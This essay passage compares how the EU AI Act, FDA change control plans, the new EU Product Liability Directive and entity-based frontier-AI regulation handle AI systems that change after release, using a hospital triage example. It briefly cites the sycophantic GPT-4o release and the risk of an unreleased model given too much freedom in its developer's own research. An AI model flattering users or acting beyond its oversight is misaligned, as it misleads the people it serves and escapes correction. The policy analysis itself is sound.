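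A plan works only for changes that the maker can describe in advance. A reviewer can judge "we will retrain the model on images from two new brands of scanner" but not "we will improve the model". This may be partly why so few AI-enabled devices have a plan. Regulators can assess a procedure, as the plans show, but there is little experience yet of how well the plans protect patients over several years of updates.

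### The case for a system view

Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) argue in *The need for a system view* that the FDA should widen its attention from products to systems. Their "system view" is sociotechnical, since a system includes the software and the people and organisations around it.

Their reason is that medical AI usually advises someone, so its effect depends on what that person does with the advice, as with a court's risk score. Doctors' behaviour may depend on their training, what insurers will pay for, and whether they expect a court to blame them for overruling the software.

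Gerke and colleagues recognise that a full assessment is a lot to ask for. It would require information that device makers don't have, such as insurers' decisions, and the FDA has authority over medical products but not over the practice of medicine. They therefore propose steps towards a full assessment, such as testing how doctors use a product in realistic conditions.

These smaller steps look more promising than the full version. The FDA can ask a maker to show that twenty radiologists find more tumours with its software than without it, but it can't reasonably ask the maker to keep every hospital's staffing constant for ten years. The inspectors who could check staffing usually work for another authority, so a system view may need several regulators with a duty to share what they find.

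### Updates and product liability

The rules so far determine when someone has to check a product, while liability law determines who pays when a product hurts somebody. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

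Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence suits products that stay the same after sale, but it would excuse much of what goes wrong with software that changes later. The new directive removes the defence when the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control, such as an update or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must also consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects it.

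The law therefore assesses the product over the time the manufacturer controls it, not the version on the day of sale. If an update makes an insulin pump give the wrong dose, it is enough to show that the manufacturer controlled the update, without showing that the updated pump is still the same system.

Substantial modification still matters under the directive, which uses the definition in product safety rules where there is one. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. The modification also restarts the period, normally ten years, within which an injured person can claim. An unclear definition in the AI Act could therefore make it unclear whom a patient can sue and by what deadline.

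The directive covers a narrow range of harm, mainly death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination or lost income alone is not grounds for a claim. A patient harmed by a triage system may have a claim, but a person who wrongly loses a job or a benefit would have to use other laws.

### The developer as the unit

In 2025 the American policy writer Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different unit of regulation for the most advanced general-purpose AI, the company that develops it. Their *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* suggests identifying these companies by, for example, how much they spend on AI research and development.

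They argue that the usual alternatives are poorly suited to the task. Laws aimed at models often apply only to those trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but that amount is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, especially when developers improve models in other ways. Laws aimed at uses can burden thousands of ordinary businesses and still miss dangers that arise within the company developing the model, before anyone outside uses it. For example, someone might steal the weights, or the company might give an unreleased model too much freedom in the company's own research.

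The proposal is attractive for systems that keep changing because a regulator can examine how a company tests and protects all its models without deciding whether the latest one counts as new. The company may replace its model four times in a year and still have the same board and security team.

EU law already assesses how developers are organised, to some extent. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), by the Commission's technology department, DG CNECT, examines part of a voluntary code for companies whose general-purpose models could pose large-scale risks. The code asks these companies to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It also asks them to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company comes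 under these rules because of its model, but the rules then assess the organisation, so what triggers a law can differ from what it assesses.

California combined the two in a frontier AI law signed in September 2025. The strictest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. They have to publish a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any material change to it within 30 days. They also have to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, so even when the law assesses the company, someone still has to decide whether a model has been substantially modified.

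One objection to entity-based regulation is that a company's size is a poor guide to danger. A small company could take a powerful model whose weights are public, remove its safeguards and stay far below any spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is more convincing if the most dangerous abilities appear first at the companies that spend most, but even then those abilities may spread to other companies within months. A large company might also divide its research among subsidiaries, though the law can count them together, as California's does.

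A good company can also release a bad product. OpenAI had testers and a release process when it shipped the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and a regulator who had approved that process would still have had to examine the model to find the fault. Assessing a developer also can't cover how a hospital uses the developer's product. Entity-based regulation therefore works best for risks that arise inside the company, as an addition to rules about products and their use.

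### One retraining and one new use

The rules differ in what they assess and in what makes someone look again:

| Rule | Unit | What reopens the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, conformity assessment | The AI system with its intended purpose | A substantial modification |
| AI Act, exemption for older systems | The type and model | A significant change in design |
| AI Act, rights assessment | The deployer's process | Facts that the deployer considers out of date |
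| FDA change control plan | The device and the procedure for changing it | A significant change outside the plan |
| Product Liability Directive | The product while the manufacturer controls it | A claim by someone it has harmed |
| Entity-based regulation | The developer | A periodic review or a change in its safety practices |

Suppose the provider retrains the triage system once all these rules apply. The share of seriously ill patients it misses falls from 10% to 8% overall but rises from 10% to 15% among patients over 75. Under the AI Act, whether the retraining needs a new assessment depends heavily on the limits the provider documented. If those limits covered each age group, the retraining falls outside them and probably needs one. If they covered only the overall figure, the provider can argue that it foresaw the change, although older patients are just as badly off in both cases.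 An FDA plan has the same weakness, but the agency has reviewed the tests beforehand and can insist on separate results for older patients.

A public hospital should update its rights assessment because the risk to one group has grown, but it can't do so unless the provider tells it about the update. An older patient who is harmed could claim under the liability directive, because the provider controlled the update. One retraining would not lead a regulator of developers to reopen anything, but the regulator might ask why the company's tests had not separated patients by age.

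Now suppose that nobody touches the software, but the hospital starts sending home every patient the software ranks as low priority, without a doctor seeing them. This is probably more dangerous than the retraining, and harder to deal with under the law. The hospital would be breaking its duty under the AI Act to follow the provider's instructions, but it is less clear that the hospital has made a substantial modification. The definition begins with a change to an AI system, and the system has not changed. The intended purpose is also, by definition, whatever the provider intended. Recital 128 supports a broader reading, since it applies whenever "the intended purpose of the system changes", but the hospital could reply that only its own purpose has changed.

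In the United States, the new use would not normally reopen the FDA's decision either, because the maker still intends the device for triage and the law generally lets doctors use an approved device in other ways. Under the liability directive, a court would ask whether the maker could reasonably have foreseen the new use. National law would govern the hospital's own carelessness. Entity-based regulation would not cover the new use.

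Article 27 fits this case best, because the hospital's description of its process is no longer true. But the hospital itself has to notice that, and it has just decided the new process is acceptable.
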